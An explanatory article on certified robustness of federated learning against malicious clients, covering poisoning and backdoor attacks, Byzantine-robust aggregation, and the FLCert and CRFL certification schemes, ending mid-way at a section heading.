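# Certified robustness of federated learning against a bounded number of malicious clients

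## What does a robustness certificate for a federated model promise?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model, the *global model*, on data that stay with *clients* such as phones, companies or hospitals. Each client trains on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model, and the server merges these changes into the global model. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard as a working example. The arrangement protects privacy, but the server cannot check the data behind a change, and an attacker may control some of the clients.

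A *certificate* is a proof that the model's prediction for one particular input stays the same under every attack within a stated bound, usually on the number of malicious clients. The proof's value depends on the exact terms of the bound, and understanding those terms requires knowing what a malicious client can do.

### One round of training, and how one client can hijack it

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the n clients and sends them the current parameters w of the global model. Each chosen client i takes many small steps that lower the model's error on its own data, arrives at parameters wᵢ, and reports the update Δᵢ = wᵢ − w. The server then computes

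w_new = w + Σ pᵢ Δᵢ

where pᵢ is client i's share of the training examples, so that the weights add up to one. Then the next round begins. The clients' datasets are typically *non-IID*, meaning that they differ from one another in distribution, since no one person's phone is representative of the population. Honest updates therefore differ from one another too, and this gives a dishonest one some cover.

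The formula lets a single malicious client control the new parameter. Take a model with one parameter, w = 1, and five clients of equal weight. Four honest clients send updates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. If the fifth is also honest and sends 0.3, the average is 0.3 and the new parameter is 1.3. If instead the fifth is malicious and wants the parameter to be −10, the average update must be −11, so the five updates must sum to −55. The honest updates sum to 1.2, so the attacker sends −56.2.

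The same attack works with any number of clients and any target. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved in one line that if the server combines updates with any fixed non-zero weights, a single malicious client can force any result. A model with millions of parameters is no safer, because the attacker can do the same calculation for each parameter separately. With more clients, the attacker has to submit a larger false value, but FedAvg sets no limit on size. The attacker doesn't really need to know what the others sent, either. If it ignores their updates and submits −55, the parameter lands at −9.76.

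### Poisoning and backdoors

A *poisoning attack* corrupts training data or model updates to make the trained model err. In data poisoning, the malicious client alters its examples, for instance by swapping labels, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it sends an arbitrary update. Cao and colleagues point out that model poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, because a malicious client could directly send any update that bad data would produce. A guarantee against arbitrary updates therefore covers both attacks, while a guarantee against altered data covers only data poisoning.

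The attacker may want to ruin the model for everyone or do something subtler, such as plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model give a chosen label whenever an input carries a chosen trigger and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. The trigger can be a patch of pixels or a natural feature. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Plain data poisoning is a poor way to plant a backdoor in federated training, because averaging dilutes one client's contribution and later rounds overwrite it.

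Their way around the dilution is *model replacement*. The attacker starts from the current global model w, trains a backdoored model X that still does its ordinary job well, and then submits the difference scaled up:

Δ = (n/η)(X − w)

Here η is a global learning rate, and the server in their set-up multiplies the sum of the updates by η/n. The two factors cancel, so the new global model is X plus a contribution from the honest updates. As training converges, the honest updates tend to cancel one another out, which leaves roughly X.

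The scaling factor was 100 in both experiments. One used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 100 clients, of whom the server picked ten per round. A single malicious client, chosen in a single round, immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. The success rate then declined gradually, and accuracy on the ordinary task did not fall. Data poisoning alone failed to plant the backdoor under the same conditions. On a next-word prediction task with about 80,000 clients, controlling eight was enough to reach a 50% success rate.

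The server may not be able to detect even an update that is a hundred times too large. Many federated systems are meant to run *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol under which the server learns only the sum of the updates, so it cannot inspect individual updates. Where the server can inspect them, the attacker can add a term to its own training objective that penalizes updates for looking unusual. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this, and their updates got past fairly sophisticated anomaly detectors.

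### What tests against known attacks establish

Many defences are supported by experiments of this kind, in which researchers design a filter for suspicious updates, run a list of published attacks against it, and report how well the model performs. The results are evidence only about the attacks tested. They are also hard to compare across papers. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey of the literature from 2017 to 2026, Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use different datasets, ways of dividing the data among clients, attack settings and metrics, which makes it difficult to assess methods or judge their practical relevance.

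Researchers also keep developing new attacks. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes one in which the compromised clients never communicate with each other and have no information about the server's defence. The paper reports that the attack still bypassed five aggregation rules built to withstand malicious clients and three other recent defences.

Some empirical defences hold up in their designers' tests. In FLTrust, the server keeps a small clean dataset of its own and weights each client's update by how well it agrees with the server's. Mouri and colleagues object that a server with its own store of client data defeats the purpose of federated learning. Gong reports in the lecture slides *Secure Federated Learning* that, with 20 malicious clients out of 100, FLTrust's error rate on handwritten digits rose from 0.05 to at most 0.06 under four attacks. A good record may well be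 reason enough to deploy a defence, but it is no reason to think that the next attack will fail.

### Byzantine-robust aggregation

A second line of work replaces the average with a rule that is harder for malicious clients to shift, and proves theorems about it. The field borrows the word *Byzantine* from distributed computing, where it describes machines that may behave arbitrarily. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two such rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The *median* takes the middle of the clients' values for each parameter separately. The *trimmed mean* discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Blanchard and colleagues proposed *Krum*, which uses a single client's update. For each update, the server sums the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours, where m is the number of malicious clients,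 and keeps the update with the smallest sum.

These rules do stop the crude attack. In the five-client example, the median of −56.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.2, and it would have been 0.3 if all five clients had been honest. The attacker wanted the updated model value to be −10, but it is 1.2 instead of 1.3.

What do the theorems say, then? Yin and colleagues assume that every client draws s examples from the same distribution and that the gradients are well behaved. (A gradient is the direction of steepest change in the error.) If the loss function is also strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, the trimmed mean ends up within a distance of order

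m/(n√s) + 1/√(ns)

of the best possible parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better than this order. If the loss is merely convex, the theorem bounds the excess loss instead. For non-convex losses, which is the case that matters for neural networks, it shows only that training passes through a point where the gradient is small.

Krum's theorem concerns the direction of the chosen update. It requires 2m + 2 < n and sufficiently accurate gradients from honest clients. With n = 100 and m = 20, the typical deviation of an honest client's gradient must be below about 1/36 of the true gradient's length. This demanding requirement gets harder to meet as training approaches an optimum and the gradient shrinks.

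More recent work measures robustness with one number. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) defines an aggregation rule as robust with coefficient κ if, for any vectors whatever and any choice of n − m of them as the honest ones,

‖A − h‖² ≤ κV

where A is the rule's output, h is the average of the honest vectors and V is their average squared distance from h. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, study the smallest κ that works for a given rule. They supply the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, which averages the several updates with the best Krum scores and which practitioners had long preferred to Krum without one. For 100 clients with 20 malicious, and 80 updates in the average, their formulas place MultiKrum's coefficient between about 1.3 and 4.4.

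They also show that no rule can have a coefficient below m/(n − 2m), which is a third in this case. So even with an ideal rule, a few malicious clients can shift the result somewhat away from the honest clients' average, and the theorems limit how far.

### Why a bound on parameters does not fix a prediction

In the single-parameter example, suppose the model answers "yes" for an input x whenever w·x exceeds 1.25. For x = 1, the honest model (w = 1.3) answers "yes", while the attacked model (w = 1.2) answers "no". The median limited the change in w to 0.1, but that was still enough to change the prediction.

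Any bound on parameters places the attacked model in a region around a reference point, and an input is guaranteed to keep its label only if every model in that region gives it that label. Proving this requires the actual size of the region, including constants, and a limit on how fast the model's output for that input changes as its parameters change. The theorems above supply neither. Order-of-magnitude bounds omit the constants. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) remark in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that an error of 1/√s and an error of 100/√s count as the same rate. For a neural network, a small gradient does not help either, since two models can both have small gradients and still classify a given image differently.

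Fang and colleagues turned this gap into an attack. In each round the attacker works out which way the global model would have moved without interference, then crafts updates that push it as far as possible the opposite way while still influencing the aggregation rule. Small deviations accumulate over the rounds. Gong's slides give the resulting error rates for 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, on digit recognition:

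| Attack | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Swapped labels | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Crafted, attacker knows own clients only | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Crafted, attacker knows all clients | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Had the testing stopped at random noise and swapped labels, Krum would have looked immune.

The experiments in the table fall partly outside the theorems' assumptions, because the clients' data were non-IID and the models included neural networks, so the results do not refute the theorems. Gong also reports that the attacks do more damage the more the clients' data differ. But real federated data are non-IID too, so the theorems do not cover the case of interest.

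### Certificates, certified accuracy and abstention

A certificate drops the parameters and speaks about the label directly. Cao and colleagues write F(C, x) for the label that a scheme F predicts for input x after training on a set C of honest clients. The *certified security level* m* of x is the largest m such that

F(C′, x) = F(C, x) for every C′ that differs from C in at most m clients.

The substituted clients may hold any data and send any updates. The models may change a great deal, as long as the prediction stays the same. For example, FLCert, which takes a vote among models trained on separate groups of clients, assumes that the model from every group containing a malicious client casts the most damaging vote possible.

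For a single FedAvg model, the level is zero in general, because one malicious client can replace the global model with any other, including one that gives x a different label.

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the definition only compares it with what the scheme would have predicted without an attack. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy at m* (CA@m), the share of test inputs that the scheme classifies correctly and whose certified security level is at least m. Some schemes *abstain*, returning no prediction when the vote is too close to certify. An abstention counts against certified accuracy, just as an error does.

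Suppose a scheme meets five images of digits:

| Input | True label | Prediction | m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | abstains | none |

CA@0 is 60%. CA@1 and CA@2 are 40%, since input 3 drops out. From m = 3 to m = 5, CA@m is 20% because only input 1 remains, and CA@6 is zero. Input 4 has the highest level but never counts because it is misclassified. Input 3 might well still be classified correctly under a real attack by one client, but there is no proof that it would be. CA@m is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and the actual accuracy may be higher. For backdoors, the same calculation applies to test images that carry the trigger.

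### Reading the small print

Two certificates with the same m can give very different guarantees, mainly because they may allow the attacker different moves. FLCert's definition lets a malicious client do anything. CRFL, a scheme that clips the parameters of one model and adds noise to them, certifies against a narrower attack. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the malicious clients train on backdoored data and scale up their updates, and the certificate holds only if the change to their data stays below a certain size. They add that a single client who ignores these restrictions can defeat the defence. Cao and colleagues proposed a competing method, but their objection is fair for any bound that the attacker has to respect voluntarily. Certificates against altered test inputs, such as those from randomized smoothing of federated models, instead guarantee that a prediction survives a small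 change to the input when nobody has tampered with the training.

According to Cao and colleagues, CRFL covers an attack in which all the malicious clients scale their updates together in one round. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that federated models go on learning after deployment, so a malicious client can expect the server to select it again. A guarantee against a one-round attack does not cover a client that misbehaves in every round.

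The certificate also depends on the proof's assumptions, including that the server is honest. FLCert fixes the random seeds of its training runs so that a group with no malicious clients produces the same model whether or not other groups are attacked. The variant that assigns clients to groups by user ID also requires that those IDs not change after registration. The bound m on the number of malicious clients is perhaps the weakest assumption, because an attacker with a powerful computer can simulate many fake phones. Attack papers commonly assume that about 20% of clients are malicious. Mouri and colleagues note that in a system with a million clients, this would mean some 200,000 devices, a great many to compromise one by one.

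Finally, the guarantee may be deterministic or probabilistic. If a scheme trains every model in its vote and counts the votes exactly, the certificate always holds. If there are too many possible groups to train a model for each, the scheme trains models for a random sample of groups and estimates the vote shares, so an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Cao and colleagues cap the probability of any false certificate in the test set at a level the user chooses. This probability comes from the sampling and is not the attacker's chance of success. If the sample is representative, no attack within the bound changes a certified label.

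## How does voting among models trained on separate groups of clients give a guarantee?

A single model trained with FedAvg has a certified security level of zero because every client's update enters the same parameters. In a voting scheme, the server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate global model in each group, and returns the label that the most models predict. A malicious client can completely corrupt its own group's model but has no effect on the others. If one label leads by a wide enough margin, a few corrupted models cannot change the winner, however the attacker corrupted them. The proof depends only on vote counts, so it applies to neural networks as well as simple models.

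### The idea in centralised training

Researchers first did this count for ordinary training, where one party holds all the data and the attacker tampers with some of the examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, sorted the training examples into N partitions with a hash, a fixed function that turns any piece of data into a number. They trained one classifier on each partition and let the classifiers vote. Adding or removing an example changes one partition and so at most one vote. Altering an example can change two votes, because it is the same as removing the old version and adding a new one. The hash depends only on the example itself (for images, they summed the pixel values). If they had assigned the examples to partitions in turn, one inserted image could have moved all the later ones into different partitions.

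At about the same time, *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved a similar guarantee for bagging, an old method that trains each classifier on a random subsample of the data. When poisoned examples are rare, most small subsamples contain none. The certificates are probabilistic because training a classifier on every possible subsample is infeasible.

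A vote can be far more accurate than the individual classifiers. Levine and Feizi split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into 1,200 partitions of about 50 images each. The average classifier was right 77% of the time and the vote almost 96%. For at least half of the test images, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay so under up to 448 insertions or deletions of training images. With 3,000 partitions, the average classifier fell below 50% accuracy, but the vote still reached 93% and the guarantee rose to 509 changes. More partitions help only while each classifier still learns something useful. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee fell from nine changes with 50 partitions to five with 250, and with 1,000 the vote was wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack.

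### From poisoned examples to malicious clients

These certificates do not carry over to federated learning, because they count poisoned examples. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) points out that one malicious client can poison as many of its own examples as it likes. If 100 clients share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 equally, each holds 500, so a guarantee against nine insertions or deletions no longer holds once one client is malicious. The guarantee also does not cover arbitrary updates, and the server could not sort the examples into partitions because it never sees them.

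They solved this by counting clients instead. Their 2021 method, ensemble federated learning, trains each global model on a random group of k clients and takes a majority vote among the models. The 2022 FLCert paper renames this method FLCert-P, for probabilistic, and adds FLCert-D, a deterministic variant that uses disjoint groups. Both can use any federated training method as the *base algorithm* within each group.

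Levine and Feizi had already contrasted their scheme with FedAvg. They thought a guarantee for FedAvg would be hard to derive because the final label depends on the averaged parameters in a highly non-linear way. Voting combines the trained models' labels, which are easy to count.

### FLCert-D: disjoint groups

Each client receives a user ID when it registers, and the server hashes this ID to a group number between 1 and N. The server then trains one global model per group with the base algorithm, fixing the random seed so that the same clients always produce the same model. To classify an input x, the server returns the most common label among the N models' predictions. If two labels tie, it returns the one with the smaller class index.

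Suppose that without an attack label y wins with n_y votes and label z comes second with n_z. Now let m clients become malicious. Each belongs to exactly one group, so at most m groups contain a malicious client. Every other group has the same members as before, arrives at the same model and casts the same vote. At worst, each affected model had voted for y and now votes for z, so

n_y′ ≥ n_y − m and n_z′ ≤ n_z + m

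Label y survives if it still has more votes than z, or if the two are level and y has the smaller index. Let 1[z<y] equal 1 when z has the smaller index and 0 otherwise. Votes are whole numbers, so both cases come down to

n_y − m ≥ n_z + m + 1[z<y]

Solving for m and rounding down gives the certified security level:

m* = ⌊(n_y − n_z − 1[z<y]) / 2⌋

The attacker gains nothing by choosing a third label instead of z, because the third label starts with no more votes. Levine and Feizi's certificate has the same form but uses partitions instead of groups.

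If 420 of N = 500 models vote for y, 50 for z and 30 for other labels, y leads z by 370 votes. Each malicious client can reduce this lead by two, so 185 of them could tie y and z at 235 votes each. The label with the smaller index wins a tie, so m* is 185 if that label is y and 184 if it is z.

Even a unanimous vote gives m* of at most N/2, which is 250 here. This limit depends only on the number of groups, so with a million clients in 500 groups, m* is still at most 250. The server can raise the limit by forming more groups, but each model is then trained on data from fewer clients.

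In use, malicious clients may already have affected the votes the server receives, but the same argument works in reverse. If the server receives 420 votes against 50 and at most 184 clients are malicious, then a run without those clients would have differed in at most 184 votes and produced the same winner. The server can therefore compute a level from the votes it receives, and that level is valid as long as the number of malicious clients does not exceed it.

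### FLCert-P: random groups

In FLCert-P the server draws each group of k clients at random from all n, so a client can belong to several groups. There are C(n, k) possible groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose for now that the server trains a model for every possible group, and let p_y and p_z be the shares of models that vote for y and z.

With m malicious clients, C(n−m, k) of the groups consist entirely of honest clients. The remaining share, 1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k), contains at least one malicious client. At worst, all of those models switch from y to z, which lowers p_y by that share and raises p_z by the same amount. So y still wins if

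p_y − p_z > 2 − 2·C(n−m, k)/C(n, k)

and m* is the largest m that satisfies this inequality.

With five clients and one model trained on each possible pair, there are ten models, and each client affects four of them. If all ten models vote for y, one malicious client can change at most four votes, so y still wins 6 to 4. Two malicious clients can change seven votes and make y lose 3 to 7, so m* = 1. If the clean vote were 9 to 1, one malicious client could force a 5 to 5 tie, and m* would be 0.

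Larger groups of clients train better models but are more likely to include a malicious client. If 100 of 1,000 clients are malicious, 19% of all possible pairs include at least one of them, compared with 65% of all possible groups of ten.

Random groups can give a stronger guarantee than disjoint ones because FLCert-P's formula accounts for malicious clients that fall into the same group and so corrupt one vote instead of two. FLCert-D's formula must assume that every malicious client is in a different group. With 1,000 clients in pairs and a unanimous vote, the FLCert-P inequality holds up to m = 292 malicious clients, against 250 for FLCert-D with 500 groups. The difference nearly disappears when attacks are small. In the centralised setting, Levine and Feizi calculated that 200 flipped labels among 60,000, with 50 labels per classifier, would affect 15.4% of classifiers trained on random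 subsets and at most 16.7% of those trained on disjoint ones.

### Estimating the vote from a sample

The server can rarely train a model on every possible group of clients. Cao, Jia and Gong did so in an experiment with activity data from 30 phone users, who form only 435 possible pairs, but 100 clients form about 17 trillion groups of ten. When there are too many groups, the server samples N of them at random, trains a model on each, and estimates p_y from the votes.

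A model trained on a random group votes for y with probability p_y, so the number of votes for y among N sampled models follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The standard Clopper-Pearson method (1934) turns the observed count into a lower bound on p_y. The bound is the value of p_y at which a count this high or higher would occur with only a small chosen probability, so the true p_y can lie below it only if the sample was unusually favourable to y. Cao and colleagues use one minus this lower bound as the upper bound on p_z. If the lower bound on p_y does not exceed one half, the scheme abstains.

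To keep the chance that any certificate among d test inputs is wrong to at most α, the server allows each certificate an error probability of at most α/d. The chance that at least one is wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it stays within α even though the server uses the same N models for all d inputs. The guarantee covers only those d inputs. If a deployed system keeps answering new queries at the same setting, the sum will eventually exceed α.

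Return to the count of 420 against 50, now from 500 random pairs of 1,000 clients. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.001, and the MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so each image gets an error probability of one in ten million. The lower bound on p_y comes out at about 0.742, although 84% of the sampled models voted for y. The upper bound on p_z is 0.258, although z received only 10% of the votes. The certificate shrinks accordingly:

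| How the server obtains the vote | m* |
|---|---|
| FLCert-D, 500 disjoint groups | 185 (184 if z has the smaller index) |
| FLCert-P, if 84% and 10% were the exact shares | 206 |
| FLCert-P, shares estimated from 500 sampled pairs | 129 |

Sampling also makes FLCert-P abstain more often. At this confidence level, FLCert-P certifies a label only if it gets at least about 310 of the 500 votes, whereas FLCert-D would certify a label that beat the runner-up by 200 votes to 150 as robust to 25 malicious clients.

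The parameters limit how many malicious clients the guarantee can cover, however easy the task. In the 2021 tests, certified accuracy reached zero at 61 malicious clients out of 1,000 on MNIST (k = 10, N = 500) and at 9 out of 30 on the activity data (k = 2). With these settings, even a unanimous vote satisfies the inequality only up to 60 and 8 malicious clients, respectively.

### What the tightness theorem assumes

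Cao and colleagues also prove that their bound for random groups is *tight*, and the FLCert paper repeats the theorem for FLCert-P. Suppose the server knows only a lower bound on p_y and an upper bound on p_z, and the two sum to at most one. Then for any set of more than m* malicious clients, some base algorithm satisfies both bounds but makes the ensemble's label change or tie with another, so no one can prove a larger m* from the same information.

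The theorem holds because it allows any base algorithm. The proof constructs a rule that checks which clients are in a group and outputs y or z accordingly. In the typical case, with a clear winner, every group containing a malicious client had voted for y and now votes for z. The result shows that a better certificate must use some fact about the training method. But no one would train a model with the constructed rule, so the theorem leaves open whether m* + 1 malicious clients could do any damage to a vote among models trained with FedAvg.

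The gap could be large. If a group of ten clients combines their updates by the median, one malicious client may well fail to change the group's vote, but the certificate still counts that vote as lost. Cao and colleagues list as a limitation that the certificate doesn't use knowledge of the task or the base algorithm. Using that knowledge is perhaps the most promising way to get better certificates.

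The true vote shares are multiples of 1/C(n, k), so the theorem also requires the server to round the lower bound up and the upper bound down to the nearest such multiple. With 499,500 possible pairs of clients, the rounding hardly changes the bounds.

The paper gives no separate tightness proof for FLCert-D, but half of one is simple. If m* + 1 malicious clients are in different groups whose models all voted for y, and all those models switch to z, then y loses. If some malicious clients share a group, they control fewer votes and y may still win, so the formula can understate the true level even in the worst case.

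A different voting scheme can also give stronger certificates without contradicting the theorem. In centralised training, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) does this by extending Deep Partition Aggregation to use each example in several overlapping training sets.

### Backdoors, untargeted attacks and inputs with a trigger

The guarantee applies whatever the attacker's goal, because the derivations assume that every model the attacker can influence casts the most damaging vote possible for the input in question. The same calculation therefore covers both backdoors and sabotage.

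The guarantee covers attacks meant to ruin the model for everyone, but only one input at a time. Such an attacker has to change many predictions with the same set of malicious clients, whereas the certificates hold even if the attacker chooses the best m clients separately for each input. Levine and Feizi note that, in their own scheme, different test images may require different poisonings. CA@m is therefore conservative for such attacks. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for centralised bagging by computing how many predictions a single attack can change at once.

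In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the test input as well as the training. Suppose the trigger is a small white square in the corner of an image of a digit. The models vote on the image with the square as they would on any other input. A certificate for that image guarantees that the attacked system gives it the same label as a clean system would, but that label may differ from the one the image would get without the square.

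Suppose the image shows a 7, the attacker wants the label 0, and with the square present, 410 of 500 clean models predict 7 while 60 predict 0. Since 0 has the smaller class index, m* = ⌊(410 − 60 − 1)/2⌋ = 174, so up to 174 malicious clients cannot make the backdoor work on this image. But if 300 of the clean models predict 0, because the square hides the top of the digit or because the attacker designed its pattern to fool image classifiers in general, the vote certifies the wrong label. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that centralised voting schemes protect against backdoors provided that the trigger would not succeed without poisoned training data.

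Cao and colleagues consider this condition mild, because a trigger has to be small to escape notice and FLCert's certified accuracy on triggered images was close to that on ordinary ones. This is reasonable for the triggers they tried, which were fixed patterns chosen in advance. The condition may not be mild for a large trigger, or for one that the attacker optimises against clean models. The certificate for the plain 7 doesn't cover those cases either, since the 7 with a trigger added is a different input.

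The server can certify an image that carries the trigger without knowing the trigger in advance, because it counts the votes on whatever input it receives.

### The server and the separation between groups

The proofs compare two sets of clients and hold everything else fixed, including the server, so FLCert's guarantee covers malicious clients but not a dishonest server. The server assigns the groups, runs the training and counts the votes, so a dishonest one can return any label. The papers do not discuss this possibility.

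Fixed random seeds are meant to keep an unattacked group's model the same, but they do not control every chance event in federated training, such as a phone losing its connection halfway through a round. The proof still holds if these events would have happened without the attack, because one can compare the attacked run with a clean run in which the same phone dropped out. However, the proof fails if a malicious client influences another group.

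Influences of this kind are easy to overlook. When Levine and Feizi adapted an image classifier, they found that it scaled the images by constants calculated from the entire training set, even when it trained on only a small part. They recalculated the constants for each partition. A federated system could make the same mistake by starting every group from a model trained by all the clients, or by tuning one learning rate on everyone's updates. One malicious client would then affect all N votes, and the formula for m* would no longer apply.

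The proof still holds if each group has a different seed, as long as the server fixes the seeds in advance. Levine and Feizi gave each partition its own seed to make the classifiers' mistakes less alike, which slightly improved the vote's accuracy in most of their tests. Cao and colleagues used one seed for all groups.

### Fixed IDs and fake clients

FLCert-D relies on fixed user IDs only to keep each client in one group. Its proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash and can choose groups, because it already assumes that the malicious clients occupy as many groups as possible. But a client that could change its ID during training could move to a second group and corrupt both groups' models, while still counting as one malicious client.

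FLCert-P is more sensitive to what the attacker knows. Its theorem concerns the vote over all possible groups, which it estimates from a sample of groups. This works if the attacker's choice of clients does not depend on the sample. An attacker who sees the sample first can pick clients that belong to several of the sampled groups. With 500 random pairs from 1,000 clients, about 80 clients belong to three or more pairs each. Together they appear in roughly 230 of the 500 pairs, while 80 clients chosen without seeing the sample would appear in about 77. In the worst case, those 80 clients could overturn a sampled vote of 420 to 50, even though it is certified against 129 malicious clients. The server should therefore keep the sample secret, at least from anyone who could still compromise clients.

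An attacker can obtain the m malicious clients by taking over honest ones or by registering fake ones, which security researchers call *sybils*. The 2021 proof assumes n clients both before and after the attack, so it covers takeovers but not additional clients. Jia and colleagues had earlier treated modified and inserted training examples separately. For the same vote, their bagging certificate tolerates more insertions than modifications, because an insertion leaves all the honest examples in place. FLCert-D's argument covers new registrations directly, because a new client changes only the group it joins.

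Hashing makes some groups especially easy for an attacker to control. If the server hashes 1,000 client IDs into 500 groups, about 68 groups will on average have no members, so their models receive no training. A single fake client assigned to one of these groups would supply all of the training updates for its model.

If client IDs hash to random groups, an attacker can control the whole vote with about 350 fake registrations, which are enough to put a fake client in more than half of 500 groups. The number of honest clients makes no difference, so a service with a million users is as exposed as one with a thousand. FLCert doesn't limit registrations, so the limit has to come from whatever makes a new identity hard to obtain. Thirty hospitals that have signed a contract can easily check one another's identity, but the operator of a free phone app would have to show that one attacker cannot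 open a few hundred accounts.

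## How does CRFL certify a single model by clipping and adding noise?

In FLCert, each voting model learns from only a fraction of the clients, because the proof relies on having models that a given malicious client cannot affect. In *CRFL* (Certifiably Robust Federated Learning), Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead train one global model on all the clients. To get a vote, the server copies that model many times, adds different random noise to the parameters of each copy, and returns the label that most copies predict. This technique is called *parameter smoothing*.

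Every copy comes from the same trained model, so a malicious client can affect all of them at once, and the guarantee has to come from the noise. The one-parameter model from the earlier example answers "yes" whenever w·x exceeds 1.25. An attack might lower w from 1.3 to 1.2. For the input x = 1.25, the answer is "yes" as long as w is above 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 99.9% of the honest model's copies and 97.7% of the attacked model's copies answer "yes", so the majority answer stays the same. For x = 1, which needs w above 1.25, the share of copies answering "yes" falls from 69% to 31%, and the majority answer changes to "no".

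If the attack can move the parameters by at most a known distance, it can change the vote shares by at most a known amount, whatever the model's internal structure. The winning class therefore stays the same if its lead is large enough. Most of the work in CRFL is bounding that distance, and most of its restrictions on the attacker are needed for that bound.

### Clipping, noise and the vote

In round t the server averages the clients' updates as in FedAvg and obtains parameters w_t. It then clips them:

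clip(w_t) = w_t / max(1, ‖w_t‖/ρ_t)

Here ‖w_t‖ is the length of the parameter vector, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Clipping leaves the model unchanged if its length is at most ρ_t. If ρ_t is 3 and the length is 6, the server halves every parameter. The server then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_t to each parameter and sends the result to the clients for the next round. *FedGraM* (2025), a paper on a later defence, notes that the server can adjust ρ_t and σ_t during training.

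CRFL clips the global model after averaging, so a malicious client can submit an update of any size. The schemes based on differential privacy instead clip each client's contribution before the server combines them.

After the last round, T, the server clips the model once more and keeps it. To classify an input, it draws M noisy copies and counts their predictions. The exact vote shares would require infinitely many copies, so the server uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed share is likely to stray from the true one. It subtracts a margin from the leading label's share to get a lower bound p_A, and adds the same margin to the runner-up's share to get an upper bound p_B. The margin is

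√(ln(1/α) / (2M))

where α is the accepted probability of error for each bound. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.01, the margin is 0.048, so 748 votes for the leader and 52 for the runner-up give p_A = 0.70 and p_B = 0.10. If p_A does not exceed p_B, the scheme abstains.

### How far one poisoned round moves the model

The proof compares an attacked training run with a clean one. In the attacked run, m malicious clients act together in a single round. Each alters some of its training examples, trains for a set number of steps, and multiplies its update by a scale factor before sending it. In the clean run, the same clients train on their unaltered data.

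In the proof, the malicious clients scale up their updates even in the clean run. A certificate therefore guarantees only that altering the data did not change the prediction. It does not cover damage from the scaling itself. Multiplying an honest update by ten can hurt a model, and the comparison would then be with the damaged model's prediction.

Malicious client i adds a change δᵢ, such as a trigger pattern, with size ‖δᵢ‖ to a fraction rᵢ of the examples in each of its training batches. In one training step, the altered examples change the average gradient by at most rᵢL‖δᵢ‖, where the constant L limits how fast the gradient changes as an example changes. The client moves its parameters by the gradient times its learning rate ηᵢ, so one step separates the poisoned run from the clean run by at most ηᵢrᵢL‖δᵢ‖.

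The gap could in principle grow by itself in later steps, since the two runs now compute gradients at different parameters. Xie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the loss is convex and smooth and that the learning rate is small. Two models that descend the same smooth bowl in small enough steps do not move apart. The gap after τᵢ steps is then at most τᵢ times the gap from one step. The client multiplies its update by its scale factor γᵢ, and the server gives it weight pᵢ, so the two averaged models differ by at most

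Σ pᵢ γᵢ τᵢ ηᵢ rᵢ L‖δᵢ‖

where the sum runs over the m malicious clients.

The server then clips both models, which cannot increase the distance between them, and adds noise. The rest of the proof compares the two resulting distributions of models using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q, this is the average of ln(P/Q) over draws from P. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, it equals d²/(2σ²), so it depends only on the ratio d/σ.

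The published bound is more cautious than this sketch and in effect allows for twice the distance. It also replaces the square of the sum by m times the sum of the squares, which is never smaller and is equal when all the malicious clients contribute alike. The result is

D ≤ (2mL²/σ²) · Σ (pᵢ γᵢ τᵢ ηᵢ rᵢ ‖δᵢ‖)²

where D is the divergence between the two models at the end of the attack round and σ is the noise level in that round.

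Xie and colleagues derive a value for L using multi-class logistic regression, a model that computes one weighted sum of the input per label and converts the sums into probabilities. Their value is L = √(2 + 2ρ + ρ²), where ρ is the clipping threshold in the attack round. Clipping therefore also keeps L finite by limiting how large the parameters can grow. Longer inputs make the gradient more sensitive, and this value of L is safe for inputs scaled to a length of at most one.

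### What later clean rounds contribute

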